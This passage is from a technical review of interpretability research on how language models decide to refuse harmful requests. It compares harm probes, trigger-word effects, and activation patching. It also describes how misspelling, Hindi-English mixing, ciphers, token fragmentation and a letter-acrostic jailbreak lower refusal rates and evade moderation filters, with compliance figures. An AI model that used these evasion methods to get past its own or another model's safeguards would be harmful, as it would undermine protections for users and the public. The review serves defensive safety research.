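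The result may not hold for other models. In less thorough tests, refusal in Llama-3.1-8B depended on broad moral content. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, refusal depended on harm, but the model's own written reasoning could cause or prevent a refusal.

### Probes can mistake wording for harm

Most of these experiments identify harm by comparing one collection of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts. A classifier can often separate the two without detecting harm itself. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last-layer hidden states of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were over 98% accurate on prompts from the same collections, but their accuracy fell by 4 to 99 percentage points on prompts from other collections. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original collections,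 mostly scoring above 95%.

The researchers next rewrote the harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so a request to make something dangerous became a request to make bread. The probes still marked most of these as harmful. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on one collection fell from 99.5% to 20.6%, then rose to 96.0% when the researchers paraphrased the harmless versions into different sentence patterns. The probes had evidently learned how the harmful prompts were phrased.

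The probes had also learned to react to alarming words. XSTest is a set of prompts that includes harmless questions containing those words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these questions as harmful.

Kwon got a much better result with a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which flagged 12% of the harmless XSTest questions. The two groups used different classifiers and chose layers differently, so it's hard to say why their results differ. Kwon's probe was still sensitive to its training data. Its average score was 0.97 on harmful requests from AdvBench, which it was trained on, but only 0.49 on the harmful requests in XSTest. Adding a second source of harmful prompts to the training data raised the false alarm rate from 12% to 64%.

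Even if a probe learns phrasing, the model's refusals may not depend on phrasing, since the model may use information the probe didn't use. To test whether they do, an experimenter has to compare refusals across prompts whose harmfulness and wording vary independently.

### Harmful requests with and without trigger words

Kwon made this comparison by sorting existing prompts into four groups of 120, based on whether the request was harmful and whether it contained trigger words from a list. Kwon fixed the list and the labels before looking at any results, then recorded how often Qwen2.5-1.5B refused and the harm probe's output.

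| Requests | Source | Refused | Average probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger words | AdvBench | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without trigger words | AdvBench | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, with trigger words | XSTest | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, without trigger words | Alpaca | 8% | 0.035 |

The most useful comparison is between the first two rows, because both groups of requests come from AdvBench. The model refused every harmful request, whether or not it contained a trigger word, and the probe score hardly differed between the groups. The second group consists of different requests that happened not to contain the listed words, not edited versions of the first group, although Kwon describes this as stripping out the trigger words.

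To compare the two factors, Kwon fitted a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of refusal as a weighted sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + 5.12 × harm + 2.20 × trigger words

Here p is the probability of refusal and b is a constant. The larger coefficient for harm agrees with the table, but its exact size means little. The model refused all 240 harmful requests, so an ordinary fit would increase the harm coefficient without limit, and its value of 5.12 must depend partly on how the fitting procedure constrained it.

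The trigger-word coefficient also reflects where the requests came from. All the harmless requests with trigger words came from XSTest, and all those without came from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. The gap between 59% and 8% therefore includes the effects of every other difference between the two collections, so Kwon treats it as an upper limit on the effect of the words.

Trigger words also cannot raise a refusal rate that is already 100%. Kwon therefore repeated the comparison on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses only 63% of plain harmful requests. It refused 66% of harmful requests with trigger words and 59% of those without, compared with 12% of harmless requests that contained them. The coefficients were 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for trigger words, so harm again mattered much more. The 7-point gap between the two harmful groups may reflect a small effect of the words, but with about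 120 requests per group it could also be chance.

In an earlier version of the analysis, Kwon found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 on XSTest between a direction for harmful content and one for refusal, and concluded that refusal depends on something separate from harm. Kwon withdrew that conclusion after the four-way comparison, because the many refusals of harmless but alarming questions had lowered the similarity. Because the choice of prompts can have this effect, HARC's measurements also call for some caution, although Chua and colleagues used different data.

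Both models in the comparison have fewer than 2 billion parameters, and much larger models might behave differently. A request without any listed trigger word also states its purpose in ordinary, correctly spelled words. The test is good evidence that these small models don't need a particular set of words to refuse, but it doesn't show whether they need the words to be spelled correctly.

### One unrelated word can cause a refusal

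Another experiment suggests that individual words matter more. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added one unrelated, alarming word to prompts. They tested eight models with up to 27 billion parameters on 130 prompts that all eight had answered. Adding the word at the end raised refusals by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

To see what the word changed inside the model, they combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words. Each pair had an alarming word and a neutral one of similar length, such as "illegal" and "compass". For each combination, they subtracted the hidden state at the end of the prompt with the neutral word from the one with the alarming word, and split the difference D into four parts:

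D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

μ is the average shift over all prompts and words. A(p) depends on the prompt, B(w) on the word, and I(p, w) on the combination of the two. In Qwen3.5-4B, μ accounted for 30% of the total squared size of the shifts and B(w) for 15%. Different alarming words therefore moved the hidden state in much the same direction.

Adding this shared direction to the original prompts raised refusals by 4 to 39 points across the eight models. Subtracting it from prompts with an added word lowered refusals by 9 to 28 points. Random directions of the same size changed refusals by at most 2 points.

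Most of the difference at the alarming word's position was specific to that word and barely predicted whether the model would refuse (a correlation of about 0.2). The part shared across words became larger than the word-specific part only at the end of the prompt, from layer 12 onwards. Late-layer MLPs contributed 73% of the shift, while direct attention from the end of the prompt to the word contributed 1%. This is some evidence against a simple form of the fragment account, in which refusal responds directly to the raw token. But the researchers did not split or misspell the words, and a word's input vector alone predicted its effect quite well (a correlation of 0.78).

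The model may also not have treated the added words as unrelated to the request. In a test on harmless prompts, 98.6% of the refusals treated the added word as part of the request. The model may therefore have refused because it interpreted the whole prompt as asking for something harmful, so this is not clean evidence that refusal responds to words rather than meaning. However, Qwen3.5-4B could often identify the stray word when asked in a separate chat, and even on those prompts the word raised refusals by 19 to 33 points.

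These results can fit with Kwon's. Qwen2.5-1.5B always refused the harmful requests in Kwon's test, while Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita chose prompts that models often or always answered. Harmful meaning may cause most refusals in clear cases, while single words may determine whether a model refuses in uncertain ones.

### How safety training attaches refusal to words

Safety training could make a model sensitive to wording because it pairs whole requests with refusals, including their harmless parts. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. The model may learn to associate refusal with the plan to deceive people, and also with phrases like "create a video" or "Can you help me".

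Researchers used GPT-4o to turn harmful training requests into harmless ones that kept as much of the original content as possible. They then trained a version of Llama 3 whose safety behaviour had been removed. Before this training, the model refused 4% of the harmless rewrites. After training it only to refuse harmful requests, it refused all the rewrites, as could be expected of a model taught only to refuse. When the training also included ordinary harmless examples, it still refused 71%. That figure fell to 45% for looser paraphrases that dropped some of the original details, so resemblance to the training requests made a difference.

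*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tests the effect of single words more directly. The researchers trained five versions of a model on the same 256 harmful requests. Most of the training answers explained what was wrong with the request without explicitly refusing it. For each version, the researchers added an explicit refusal only where the request contained a chosen keyword, such as "money", which affected about 51 answers. Each version then became less likely to answer harmless questions containing its keyword, while its answers to other questions stayed largely the same.

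A developer can thus accidentally teach a model to associate a word with refusal, even one as ordinary as "money". The model may also have learned about the harm itself, so both the wording and the meaning of the same request can trigger refusal. Misspelling might weaken the effect of one more than the other.

### A word that was not assembled before the reply

Some harmful requests contain no alarming words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines one such request to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The model refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with two household products together because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, but it would write one for either product alone. The refusal must therefore depend on something the model inferred from the combination.

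The researchers traced such cases with attribution graphs, which break a model's computation into features that each respond to a recognisable concept, and estimate how much each feature contributes to the next token. They found that features for particular dangers feed into more general features for harmful requests, which promote refusal. They suggest that models learn about individual dangers in general training and that safety training then connects them. This agrees with Reblitz-Richardson's finding that the refusal direction is mostly new after safety training.

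The same study includes a jailbreak in which the name of a dangerous object was given only by the initial letters of other words, as five words could spell "table". The model wrote the hidden word at the start of its reply. The graph showed that separate processes had each found a letter and raised the probability of the matching output, without the model ever combining the letters into an internal representation of the word. When it chose the first token of its reply, it therefore had no representation of a dangerous object that could trigger a refusal.

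After writing the word, the model had features for the object but still had not connected them with the earlier request for instructions. Two features related to harmful requests were active at only about 30% and 10% of their level in a direct request. The model made the connection after restating the task in its own words, when features for the complete request reached about 80% of their usual strength. Even then, the probability of an immediate refusal was only about 5%. The model continued its sentence, giving some harmful information, and refused at the start of the next one.

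The researchers tested this explanation by activating a feature for the complete request as soon as the model had written the word, which could make it refuse at once. Activating features for the object in general raised the probability of refusal to no more than 6%. In this case, refusal depended on the model combining the alarming word with what the user wanted done.

The model could recognise the request and had been trained to refuse it, but it recognised the request too late, after it had begun to reply. Refusal then had to compete with the model's tendency to finish a sentence it had started. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this as a tension between grammatical coherence and safety. Chua and colleagues saw a similar delay in Llama-3.1-8B, where some jailbreaks suppressed the harmfulness or refusal signal in the prompt, but both signals were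 strong again while the model was writing its harmful answer. A model that writes out private reasoning before it replies might have time to assemble the word first.

The Claude study covers one jailbreak on one older model, and attribution graphs capture only part of the computation. They don't show why the model attends to some positions and not others. Attention probably mattered here, because the model failed to connect information at two positions.

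By contrast, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that when the letters of the same word appeared in order with spaces between them, the model assembled the word before replying and refused immediately. It also refused a harmless safety question about the object when the word was spaced out, but answered a similar question with normal spelling. The graph contained no features for the specific harmful request, so this refusal did not seem to depend on what the user wanted done. The researchers suspect that the spacing resembled jailbreaks the model had learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature for disguised text that would confirm this.

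## Whether the safety signal survives misspelling and encoding

When a model answers a misspelled harmful request, researchers can test whether it still represented the harm by applying a probe trained on plain text to altered text. If the probe still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, the model probably represents harm similarly in both. If the probe fails, there are several possible reasons, and most of the disagreement is over how to tell which is correct.

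### Compliance and relevance on misspelled text

In *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) studied a style common in text messages that mixes Hindi and English in Latin letters and spells some words by sound. They prepared three versions of each of 460 harmful prompts from existing test collections: plain English, mixed Hindi and English, and the mixed version with its sensitive words misspelled. They gave every version to four models at six levels of randomness.

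A judge model gave each reply two scores. Compliance is the share of replies that were harmful. Relevance measures whether the replies were about what the prompt asked:

relevance = relevant replies / (relevant replies + irrelevant replies)

Refusals don't count towards relevance, so it describes only the prompts that a model tried to answer.

| Model | Compliance: English | Compliance: mixed | Compliance: mixed, misspelled | Relevance: English | Relevance: mixed | Relevance: mixed, misspelled |
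|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

Llama's compliance rose about tenfold between the first version and the third, while its replies stayed on topic. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern. This rules out the explanation that the models couldn't read the prompts in most cases, although staying on topic is a loose test of understanding. Most words in each prompt were spelled normally, so a model could work out the subject without recovering every misspelled word.

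Misspelling did not add to the effect of mixing languages for Gemma and Mistral. Compliance fell slightly and relevance fell a lot, so these models probably understood less of the text. Mistral also complied with 68% of the plain English prompts, which limited how much its compliance could rise.

Llama and GPT-4o-mini could still refuse misspelled text. When Aswal and Jaiswal added well-known jailbreak templates to the misspelled prompts, compliance fell to 0.21 or less in both models, presumably because the templates were familiar enough to trigger refusals.

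The researchers also ran the prompts through OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged about 61% of the plain English ones but only 7.39% of the misspelled Hindi-English ones. They report no figure for Hindi-English prompts with normal spelling, so the drop could come from the Hindi as much as from the misspelling.

A filter that blocks unusual text would not have helped, because it would have blocked harmless misspelled prompts along with the harmful ones. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, was about 420 for the harmful misspelled prompts and 440 for the harmless ones, compared with 23 and 26 in plain English.

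In a separate test of image generation with 110 prompts, however, Google's content filter blocked more altered prompts than plain ones: 39 in plain English, 58 in the mixed version and 53 in the misspelled version. Part of the increase occurred because the model itself refused fewer of the altered prompts, which left more for the filter to block.

### Which words contribute to a refusal

To explain the missed refusals, Aswal and Jaiswal measured how much each token in a prompt contributed to a refusal by Llama-3-8B. They used a method called integrated gradients. In its basic form, the contribution of input value i is

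aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

x is the real input, x′ is a neutral starting point, and F is the model's score for a chosen output, here the text of a refusal. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from x′ to x. The integral adds up how strongly F responds to each value along the way, and adding the results for all the values at one token gives that token's contribution. The researchers calculated these contributions at the embedding layer, where the model looks up each token's vector, and at layers 1, 8 and 16.

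In the plain English version, alarming words contributed strongly to the refusal up to layer 8, and some did so up to layer 16. The mixed version gave a similar result. In the misspelled version, the fragments of those words contributed little. Aswal and Jaiswal conclude, in line with the fragment account, that the tokenizer is the root cause, because it breaks alarming words into harmless-looking pieces that don't trigger refusal.

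The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks because the researchers analysed only prompts where Llama rarely complied with the mixed version but complied at least half the time with the misspelled one. For prompts chosen this way, something in the misspelled version had to contribute less to refusal.

Splitting a word can also hide its contribution. The researchers' plots leave out every token with a score between −0.20 and 0.20. A word that scores 0.60 as one token would disappear if five fragments shared that score equally, at 0.12 each.

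Another difficulty is that the third version of their worked example misspells one sensitive word but replaces another, along with several ordinary English words, with Hindi. One word that lost influence kept its normal spelling, so the tokenizer can't have caused that loss by splitting the word.

Mixing languages in a prompt can have the same effect without any misspelling. Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, compared the influence of matching words in original and mixed-language prompts. In every language they tested, including Hindi and Bengali, words that carried the harmful meaning had much less influence in the mixed prompts.

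Aswal and Jaiswal's three versions can't completely separate the effect of language from that of spelling. In Llama, adding Hindi raised compliance by 0.285 and then misspelling the mixed text raised it by another 0.284, but misspelling might have a different effect on text that is entirely English. A misspelled English version would have tested this, and a version with normal spelling but different token splits would have tested fragmentation on its own.

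### A probe that transfers only in the middle layers

Aswal and Jaiswal next looked for the layer at which Llama's safety signal fails. For comparison, they took harmless everyday instructions from a public collection called Dolly and converted them into the same styles. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over all positions in a prompt and trained a probe on these averages to separate harmful English prompts from harmless ones. They then tested the probe on new English prompts and on the misspelled versions.

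The probes were about 99% accurate on English at every layer. On misspelled text, their accuracy was about 50% (chance) at the embedding layer, rose to about 99% in layers 7 to 17, and fell back to about 50% in layers 24 to 32.

The early rise fits other research on how models rebuild words. By layer 6, Llama 2-7B had mostly rebuilt words that were split into six pieces, so a similar model could have recovered most of the misspelled words by layer 7. From layer 7 to layer 17, Llama-3-8B apparently represents plain and misspelled harmful prompts in a shared form. Aswal and Jaiswal argue that this shared form explains how the model understands the misspelled text, and that the later collapse explains why it doesn't refuse.

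This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of their attribution analysis. If the harmful meaning is available in layers 7 to 17, the model has rebuilt it from the harmless-looking fragments. The fragment account could still hold if refusal doesn't depend on that rebuilt meaning, but the mismatch and enforcement accounts explain the result at least as well.

However, the probes may have detected a difference in topic rather than harm. They were almost perfect on English even in the earliest layers, where the model has combined very little, so vocabulary alone could probably separate the two collections. In the middle layers, the probes may have detected the same difference after the model had rebuilt the words. In the tests by Wang, Wei and colleagues, some of the probes that responded to phrasing rather than harm had been trained with Dolly as the harmless collection.

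### Lost information or a shifted representation

A probe's accuracy can be 50% either because the hidden states no longer contain the information or because the probe's threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose a probe gives harmful English prompts a score of about 3 and harmless ones about −3, and labels anything above 0 as harmful. If misspelling lowers every score by 4, the harmful prompts score about −1 and the harmless ones about −7. The probe then labels every prompt harmless, so its accuracy is 50% if the two groups are the same size. The scores still separate the groups perfectly, so the AUROC is 1.0. Aswal and Jaiswal report accuracy, so their late-layer result could reflect either problem.

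Wang, Wei and colleagues found that their probes lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts in plain English, which fits this pattern. One of their probes for Llama-3.1-8B correctly labelled 94.2% of the harmless Dolly prompts but only 7.5% and 15.2% of the harmful prompts in two other collections. On equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, its accuracy would have been between 51% and 55%.

Translation can shift a representation without removing the information. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages common on the web and 43.9% in rare ones such as Khmer and Yoruba. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction v from the common languages and scored each prompt by how far its hidden state h lay along that direction:

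s = h · v

In most languages, this score separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.85, even where the model usually failed to refuse. But harmful prompts in rare languages had lower scores, so fewer reached the range in which the model refuses. Adjusting the threshold with one or two examples of each kind often improved the classification. Using a calibrated classifier to decide whether to add or remove the harmfulness direction widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points to 54.5.

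If misspelling has the same effect, the model has the information it needs, but the signal is too weak to cause a refusal. Nobody has shown this by reporting the AUROC at each layer for misspelled text. Aziz and colleagues also found that the model still answered some prompts after they added the direction, so a weak signal doesn't explain every failure.

Even a high AUROC may exaggerate how much of the safety signal survives. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) replied that Aziz and colleagues had used harmless prompts that were too easy to tell from the harmful ones. Balani and Panda trained probes on English and tested them on translations into nine languages. In one condition, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions. In the other, harmful and harmless prompts both came from XSTest, whose harmless questions contain alarming words. The table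 shows the AUROC in Qwen2.5-7B for some of the languages.

| Language | Ordinary harmless prompts | Alarming but harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The last three languages had a large loss that didn't show up on the ordinary prompts. Translation quality doesn't fully explain it, because Telugu lost far more than Vietnamese and Arabic, whose translations scored about as well in an automatic check. Languages that need more tokens per word tended to lose more, although nine languages are too few to separate this from how rare each language is. But heavy fragmentation doesn't always destroy the signal. Qwen uses about as many tokens per word for Hindi as for Amharic, yet Hindi lost only 0.069.

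The probe worked best at layer 13 of 28 when the harmless prompts were ordinary and at layer 23 when they sounded alarming, so finer distinctions about harm may form in later layers. Aswal and Jaiswal used ordinary harmless prompts from Dolly, so their good results in layers 7 to 17 may show only that Llama had recovered the topic of each misspelled prompt.

### When a probe recognises the prompt

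Tests can also overstate how well a probe transfers. The harm probe that Zhang, Xu and colleagues withdrew had separated harmful from harmless look-alike text almost perfectly in all four of their models, but they had trained it on plain versions of the same prompts.

When a model can decode an altered prompt, its hidden state resembles the one for the plain version, so the probe could recognise prompts from its training. When the researchers tested the probe only on prompts it had never seen, the score fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, depending on the model. These scores were lower than those of the same kind of probe on new prompts in plain text.

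Some of the remaining signal may reflect prompt length rather than harm. The harmful prompts averaged 86 characters, compared with 74 for the harmless ones, and length alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.654.

The lower scores suggest that look-alike characters degrade the harm signal, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues don't draw that conclusion because they tested only 100 prompts of each kind and didn't intervene on the model. Balani and Panda trained on English versions of the prompts they later tested in translation, so their scores for languages like Hindi may be too high. Aswal and Jaiswal avoided this mistake by testing on altered versions of prompts outside the training set.

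### Why late layers might differ

The late-layer collapse in Llama may be unrelated to safety. Hidden states start as representations of the input tokens and end as predictions of the next token. The likely next tokens after a misspelled mixture of Hindi and English differ greatly from those after plain English. A probe trained on English could therefore fail in the early and late layers but succeed in the middle, where the model represents meaning more abstractly. To test this, researchers could train a probe to distinguish between harmless topics, such as cooking and travel. If that probe also failed on misspelled text in the late layers, the collapse would be weak evidence about refusal.

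The missed refusal could also cause the collapse. By the late layers, hidden states for a harmful English prompt may partly reflect that the model is about to refuse, and a probe trained there could learn to detect this. That signal is absent when the model is about to answer a misspelled prompt, whether or not it has recognised the harm. Chua and colleagues found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so it matters which of the two a late-layer probe detects. Averaging over every position makes this explanation less likely, because a decision to refuse should appear mainly at the end of the prompt.

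Similarity between two internal directions is also an unreliable guide to behaviour. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended earlier tests of refusal directions to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5-14B. Directions from languages in which the model refuses reasonably well mostly worked in other languages, but directions from languages in which it rarely refuses didn't reliably control refusal in any language. Geometric similarity only partly predicted which directions would work.

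### Retraining the later layers

Aswal and Jaiswal followed their probe study with an intervention. They froze Llama up to layer 17 and trained layers 18 to 32 to treat a misspelled prompt like its English version. The training reduced the sum of two quantities:

L_align = average over layers 18–32 of [1 − cos(h_English, h_misspelled)]

L_distill = τ² × KL(p_English ‖ p_misspelled)

L_align is small when the average hidden states for the two versions point in the same direction. L_distill is small when the model makes the same next-token predictions, p, for both. The constant τ, set to 2, smooths the predictions before the comparison. The original model's behaviour on English is the fixed target, so training needs no newly written refusals.

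The researchers tested the result on 521 misspelled prompts that a model had generated automatically.

| Training | Compliance | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Match hidden states only | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Match predictions only | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Match both | 0.22 | 0.91 |

Training on both quantities cut compliance by about half and brought the late-layer probes to between 90% and 99% accuracy on misspelled text. Aswal and Jaiswal take this as causal evidence that safety breaks down after layer 17.

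The second row of the table is evidence against using the probes to explain why the model complies. Matching only the hidden states also restored probe accuracy, but compliance barely fell and the replies became much less relevant. A model can therefore represent misspelled and plain prompts alike, as measured by the probes, and still fail to refuse.

Matching predictions worked much better. This is unsurprising, because if the model refuses the English version, training it to predict the same tokens for the misspelled version teaches it to refuse that too. The result also shows that, at least for many prompts, the hidden states at layer 17 contain enough information for later layers to learn when to refuse. The earlier layers were frozen, so the later ones could only use the information already in those states.

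The experiment shows that retraining the layers after layer 17 can repair the fault, but not that the fault began there. All three training variants froze the same layers and trained the same later ones, so the experiment didn't test whether retraining layers 1 to 17, or any other large group, would have reduced compliance just as much.

The training could also have made the model more likely to refuse misspelled text in general. The relevance measure wouldn't reveal this because it excludes refusals. Checking would require testing the model on harmless misspelled prompts.

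### Probes on ciphers

Ciphers allow a cleaner test, because researchers can compare a model that can't read a cipher with a version of the same model that can. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, using probes that monitor conversations for dangerous requests about biology.

Their main aim was to stop probes from reacting to single alarming words. At each token t, their probe computes a score zₜ from values inside the model. It averages this over the latest 16 tokens:

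z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

A conversation's score is the average of its eight highest values of z̄ₜ. One word can still dominate this average, because each token can belong to as many as 16 overlapping windows. The researchers therefore added a training penalty for uneven scores in harmless conversations.

The new probe caught about 36% more harmful conversations than strong earlier probes at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. But all the probes, including the new one, did worse on a set of 448 harmless prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typing error, that contained alarming biological terms.

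The cipher test used five ciphers that alter text character by character. One swaps neighbouring letters, so "table" becomes "atlbe", and another replaces each character with its numerical code. The researchers trained the probe on plain text and then, without retraining it, applied it to the original model and to versions that had learned to read each cipher through further training.

| Cipher | AUROC, model can't read it | AUROC, model can read it |
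|---|---|---|
| Numerical codes | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| Letters in a different order | 0.620 | 0.988 |
| Grid coordinates | 0.615 | 0.971 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 0.642 | 0.989 |
| Substituted letters | 0.615 | 0.987 |

On plain text, the AUROC was 0.999. Three other kinds of probe gave similar results, scoring 0.57 to 0.67 before the model could read the cipher and 0.96 to 0.99 afterwards.

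After the model learned a cipher, a probe for plain text could recognise harmful conversations from the model's representations of the enciphered text, although almost every token was different. This is good evidence that the harm signal depends on understanding the text and doesn't require familiar tokens. The harmful and harmless conversations came from different sources, so the probe could have learned differences in style or topic. But it could detect those differences only if the model had decoded the text, which rules out most explanations based on the surface of the text.

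This result and the collapse in Aswal and Jaiswal's late layers are both consistent with a model that represents the harm in its middle layers and then may not use it. He and colleagues gave their probe values from all layers at once, so it could rely on the middle ones. They also reported AUROC, which doesn't change if every score shifts by the same amount.

The cipher test didn't measure refusals. The high scores show that a monitor could detect the harm, but the model might still have answered. Further training may also teach a model to read a cipher differently than general training would.

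### Misspelling and encoding fail differently

Misspelling and encoding can differ only in how much of the text they change. Swapping two letters in one word is a spelling mistake, but doing this to every pair of letters in a conversation produces a cipher that Llama-3.1-8B could hardly read. Safety depends on whether the model recovers the meaning.

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) tested several kinds of altered text by giving 2,100 prompts to each of five open models. It counted failures to understand a prompt separately from safe replies. The models mostly still understood prompts altered with emoji or invisible characters, and the effect of these changes on harmful compliance varied by model. Leetspeak and encoded text reduced harmful compliance almost to zero, because the models often couldn't decipher the prompts.

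With light misspelling, the main problem is usually that the model understands the request but doesn't refuse it. Developers could use a probe on the middle layers to catch such requests. With an encoding the model can't read, the same probe would find almost nothing. If the model learns to read the encoding, results from He and colleagues suggest that the harm signal appears without any special safety training, but a refusal may not follow.

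Timing can also limit what a probe detects. A probe run only on the prompt will miss a harmful request in a cipher that the model has to decode in writing. The probes in He et al. keep running while the model replies, so they could detect the harm once the decoded words appear.

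## Patching and retraining studies of fragmented words

Probes can show that a model still represents harm when words are misspelled, but they can't show why it stops refusing. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Liu and Wu (2026) propose that changing characters makes the tokenizer break safety-relevant words into fragments, and that safety training includes no prompts with such fragments, so models fail to refuse them. To test this, they looked for fragmented prompts in training data, measured refusal in five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, used activation patching to locate the fault, and then tried to repair it by training on fragmented prompts.

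### Fragmented prompts are missing from public safety data

Li and his co-authors scanned 30,000 examples from public alignment datasets, which developers use to train models to behave as intended, and found no deliberately fragmented prompts. To check that the scan worked, they ran it on prompts they knew were fragmented. It detected at least 99% of those altered enough to affect whether a model refuses.

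If the 30,000 examples are a fair sample, the true share of such prompts is probably below 1 in 10,000. If the share were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Models may still encounter some broken words in safety training. The scan looked for deliberate, fairly heavy alteration rather than ordinary typing errors, which are common. The private data used to train models such as Llama and Gemma may also differ from the public datasets.

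### From the first token to a harmful answer

Li and colleagues measured refusal by checking whether the model favoured a refusal at the first token of its reply. This is a sensible measure because safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few output tokens, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. A reply that doesn't start with a refusal often continues without one.

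The researchers used prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, that the models refused in plain text. After they fragmented the safety-relevant words, the first-token refusal signal disappeared on 80% to 100% of these prompts, depending on the model. But only 48% of those changes led to a harmful answer (29% to 65% across models), so counting only first tokens would have roughly doubled the number of reported failures.

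The first-token measure is still useful for predicting how a model will behave. Its AUROC was 0.84 across all five models and ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 for individual models. The rates of harmful answers are less certain. Three automatic judges agreed on which conditions were worse, but the rates could be off by about 18 percentage points.

In further experiments, the researchers altered selected words and traced the disruption to the safety-relevant ones. This is stronger evidence than the attribution scores that Aswal and Jaiswal calculated, because the researchers changed the words and observed the effect. It also counts against the idea that odd spelling anywhere in a prompt is enough to prevent a refusal.

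However, refusal might depend on a safety-relevant word's usual token or on its meaning, which the model recovers less well from fragments. Dependence on meaning is plausible when characters are changed, because this damages the word's spelling as well as changing how it is split into tokens. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, Llama2-7B recovered misspelled words less often than words that were only split differently.

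### What a late patch can show

Li and colleagues used activation patching to locate the disturbed signal in roughly the last 30% of layers, or from about layer 23 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Similar models have mostly finished rebuilding split words by layer 6. Taken at face value, the result suggests that the model rebuilds the word and refusal fails much later, which would favour the mismatch or enforcement account over the fragment account.

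How far the result supports this depends on the token positions the patch covers. At the last position of the prompt, a late patch can restore refusal almost automatically. With some rescaling left out, the model's scores for the first token of its reply are

z = U h_L

where h_L is the hidden state at the last position after the final layer, and U is the matrix that converts it into one score per token. If a researcher copies h_L from the plain-text run, z becomes identical to the plain-text scores, and the model starts to refuse. This happens whatever went wrong and wherever it began. A few layers earlier, the result is only slightly less certain, because little computation remains. Such a patch shows that the difference has reached the last position, which the reply had already shown.

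*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examined a model that refused less after further training on harmless data. Patching at the first generated position identified the final layer as the main cause of the change. But readings from earlier layers showed that the signal for complying rose sooner and higher than in the original model, so at least part of the cause came before the final layer, even though that layer controlled the output.

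*Question, Then Affirm* shows that the effect of patching a layer can depend on which token position is patched. The researchers took seven cases where a 64-layer model refused a statement but not the matching question. They copied hidden states from the question into the run on the statement to see whether the refusal would disappear. Copying only the state at the punctuation mark changed none of the cases. Copying the state at the last position of the prompt removed the refusal in four cases at layers 51 to 54 and in five at layer 55.

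The direction of copying also matters. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that Li, Liu and Wu tested, on requests for texts such as speeches and blog posts. The table covers 66 pairs of prompts. The first column of scores shows how often copying from an answered prompt produced an answer, and the second shows how often copying from a refused prompt produced a refusal.

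| Layer (of 28) | Answer produced | Refusal produced |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 22 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| 26 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

Copying at layers 22 and 26, both in the last 30% of the model, almost never restored refusal. These prompts contained no misspelled words, so the result doesn't contradict the late location that Li, Liu and Wu found, but it shows that copying at late layers can't always restore refusal, even in the same model.

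Patching experiments also need a control that copies in unrelated states, because Kwon found that overwriting whole hidden states can produce refusals even when the copied states come from harmless prompts.

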